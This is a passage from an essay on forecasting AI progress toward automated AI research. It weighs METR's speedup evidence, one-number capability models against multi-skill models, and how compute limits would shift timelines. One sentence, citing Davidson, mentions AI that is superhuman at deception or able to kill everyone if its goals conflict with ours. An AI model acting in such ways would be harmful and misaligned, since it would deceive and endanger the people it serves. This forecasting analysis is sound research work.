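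METR's result mainly tests how fast the single number grows. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a doubling of Anthropic's progress on ECI. The result also bears on the feedback loop, since it suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, but a one-number model can match it with a larger feedback parameter. ECI growth would also have sped up if Anthropic had concentrated on well-specified tasks while its models improved no faster at other work. The automated share of all work would then have risen by less than the ECI curve implies.

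For one of their new estimates, Lifland and colleagues kept the August model and discarded every simulated run that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Because the model had treated such a speedup as very unlikely, those runs may be fast because of unusual combinations of parameters. When the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later. The group looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Discarding runs can't correct a mistake in the equations, because every run uses them.

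Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises an objection that concerns the one-number assumption. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but AI might still need data from other fields before it could beat experts in them, and faster AI research might not make that data arrive sooner. The AI Futures Model can't represent this delay because it derives general abilities from research abilities by a rough conversion.

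Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration, because METR didn't rule out a larger supply of chips for experiments as a cause. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling that supply relative to its trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important. He cites a survey at OpenAI in which the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies only a 1.10- to 1.12-fold speedup in overall progress. However, the survey used GPT-5.2 as the baseline, so it leaves out the help that researchers were already getting from that model.

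The forecast depends on what caused the speedup. A speedup from AI assistance should grow as AI improves, while one from extra chips lasts only if the company keeps adding chips faster than before.

A more direct test of the one-number assumption compares the index with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) does this with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the time horizons forecasters infer from ECI were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could correct for a constant ratio of 33 by raising the thresholds for real work by about five doublings, but a growing ratio would be a serious problem because a given rise in the index would then bring less and less automation.

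Naam finds that the gap is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's test tasks and randomly chosen work inside AI companies at only two- or threefold, and reports no sign of rapid growth. Naam starts from horizons inferred from ECI, while Redwood Research starts from METR's own tasks, so both could be right if the inference from ECI has become unreliable.

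### Choosing a model for the question

#### Overall timing on current trends

A one-number model is a sensible first choice for questions such as when AI will be able to do half of AI research. It works if AI skills keep advancing in roughly the same mix as in the data used to fit the model. Errors on individual tasks matter much less when forecasting 50% automation than when forecasting near-full automation.

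The forecaster should vary the growth rate first, since past forecasts have most clearly gone wrong there. If a milestone was 24 months away at the old pace, it is 22 months away at the low end of METR's range, 12 at the central estimate and about 8 at the high end. Golub asks what would happen if growth that looks exponential turned out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, so some runs should let progress in chips or software level off. The forecaster should then vary today's automated share and the steepness of the curve.

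The forecaster should state which benchmarks go into the index, which kinds of work the percentage covers and when the data end. They should also state whether the forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project left this unclear until August 2026, when it specified that its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible. The forecaster should also publish a prediction for something measurable within a few months. The AI Futures Project could tell by November that its August model had a problem because the model gave a probability for the speedup by that date.

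#### The length of the final stretch

Kwa presents his model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of how quickly AI improves afterward, because the model doesn't separate research taste from coding. Forecasting the last part of takeoff requires modeling at least two skills or groups of tasks, one of them slow, and the highest thresholds should not depend on the lower ones.

The inputs to vary are the growth rate of the slowest skill, whether AI research can speed up that growth, how the skills' thresholds are related, and whether some tasks always need people. There is so little data on these inputs that a few scenarios are more informative than a single median. Giving the one-number result beside the scenarios shows how much the extra structure changes the forecast.

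The forecaster should disclose what "full automation" includes and any adjustments made by hand. Halstead's August forecast is a good example. His model left out automated hardware research, which would make very long takeoffs unlikely, so he capped the time from Automated Coder to expert-level AI. Each run had an equal chance of a two-year, five-year or ten-year cap, or no cap. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These numbers are guesses, but readers can replace them with their own.

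#### The effect of a policy

To forecast the effects of a policy that changes the mix of inputs, a model should track training compute, experiment compute, researchers and data separately. The AI Futures Project took a step toward this in August by simulating the leading company's training run. Better algorithms now take effect in the model only after the company has trained a system with them, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and lets the model estimate the effect of limits on compute.

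Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, software efficiency grows sixfold a year, and a milestone requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI has today. AI reaches the milestone in 2.9 years. If a new rule stops training runs from growing and software progress continues unchanged, it takes 5.1 years. If half of the software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, depended on larger training runs, it takes 10.3 years under the same rule. The rule therefore delays the milestone by about two years or about seven, even though the past growth of effective compute is the same in both cases.

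The forecaster should vary both that dependence and how easily companies can move chips between training, experiments and running AI. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, limiting it would slow Anthropic more than METR's 80% figure suggests. If the policy affects skills unequally, for example by restricting medical data, the forecaster should also model skills separately. The forecaster should state which inputs the policy leaves free, how companies are assumed to respond, and which estimates predate any such policy.

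#### The date of one ability

An automation curve gives the share of tasks AI can do but doesn't identify them. A forecast that AI will be able to do 40% of cognitive tasks in a certain year doesn't specify whether persuading voters is one of them. Davidson lists milestones that his framework can predict, such as AI that could readily add $10 trillion a year to world output or automate 30% of research and development. The framework can't predict when AI will have situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its own circumstances), be superhuman at persuasion or deception, or be able to kill everyone if its goals conflict with ours. Davidson thinks these abilities are plausibly correlated with the milestones, but the framework doesn't estimate how closely.

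To forecast a single ability, a forecaster should extrapolate results from tests of that ability and use the one-number model only as a rough check. Trends can differ widely even between closely related abilities. Redwood Research had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seems to be around 20 times as long. That is an error of 2.3 doublings, or about nine months if horizons double every four months. The error could be larger for an ability like persuasion, which has much less in common with programming than two kinds of programming have with each other.

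The forecast should vary the pass mark, the compute allowed for each attempt and the developer whose systems are tested. It should also disclose how the tests differ from real use and how closely the ability has followed the general index so far. If nobody has tested the ability across several generations of AI, there is no trend to extrapolate, and any date taken from the automation curve depends on a guess about where that ability falls in the order of tasks.
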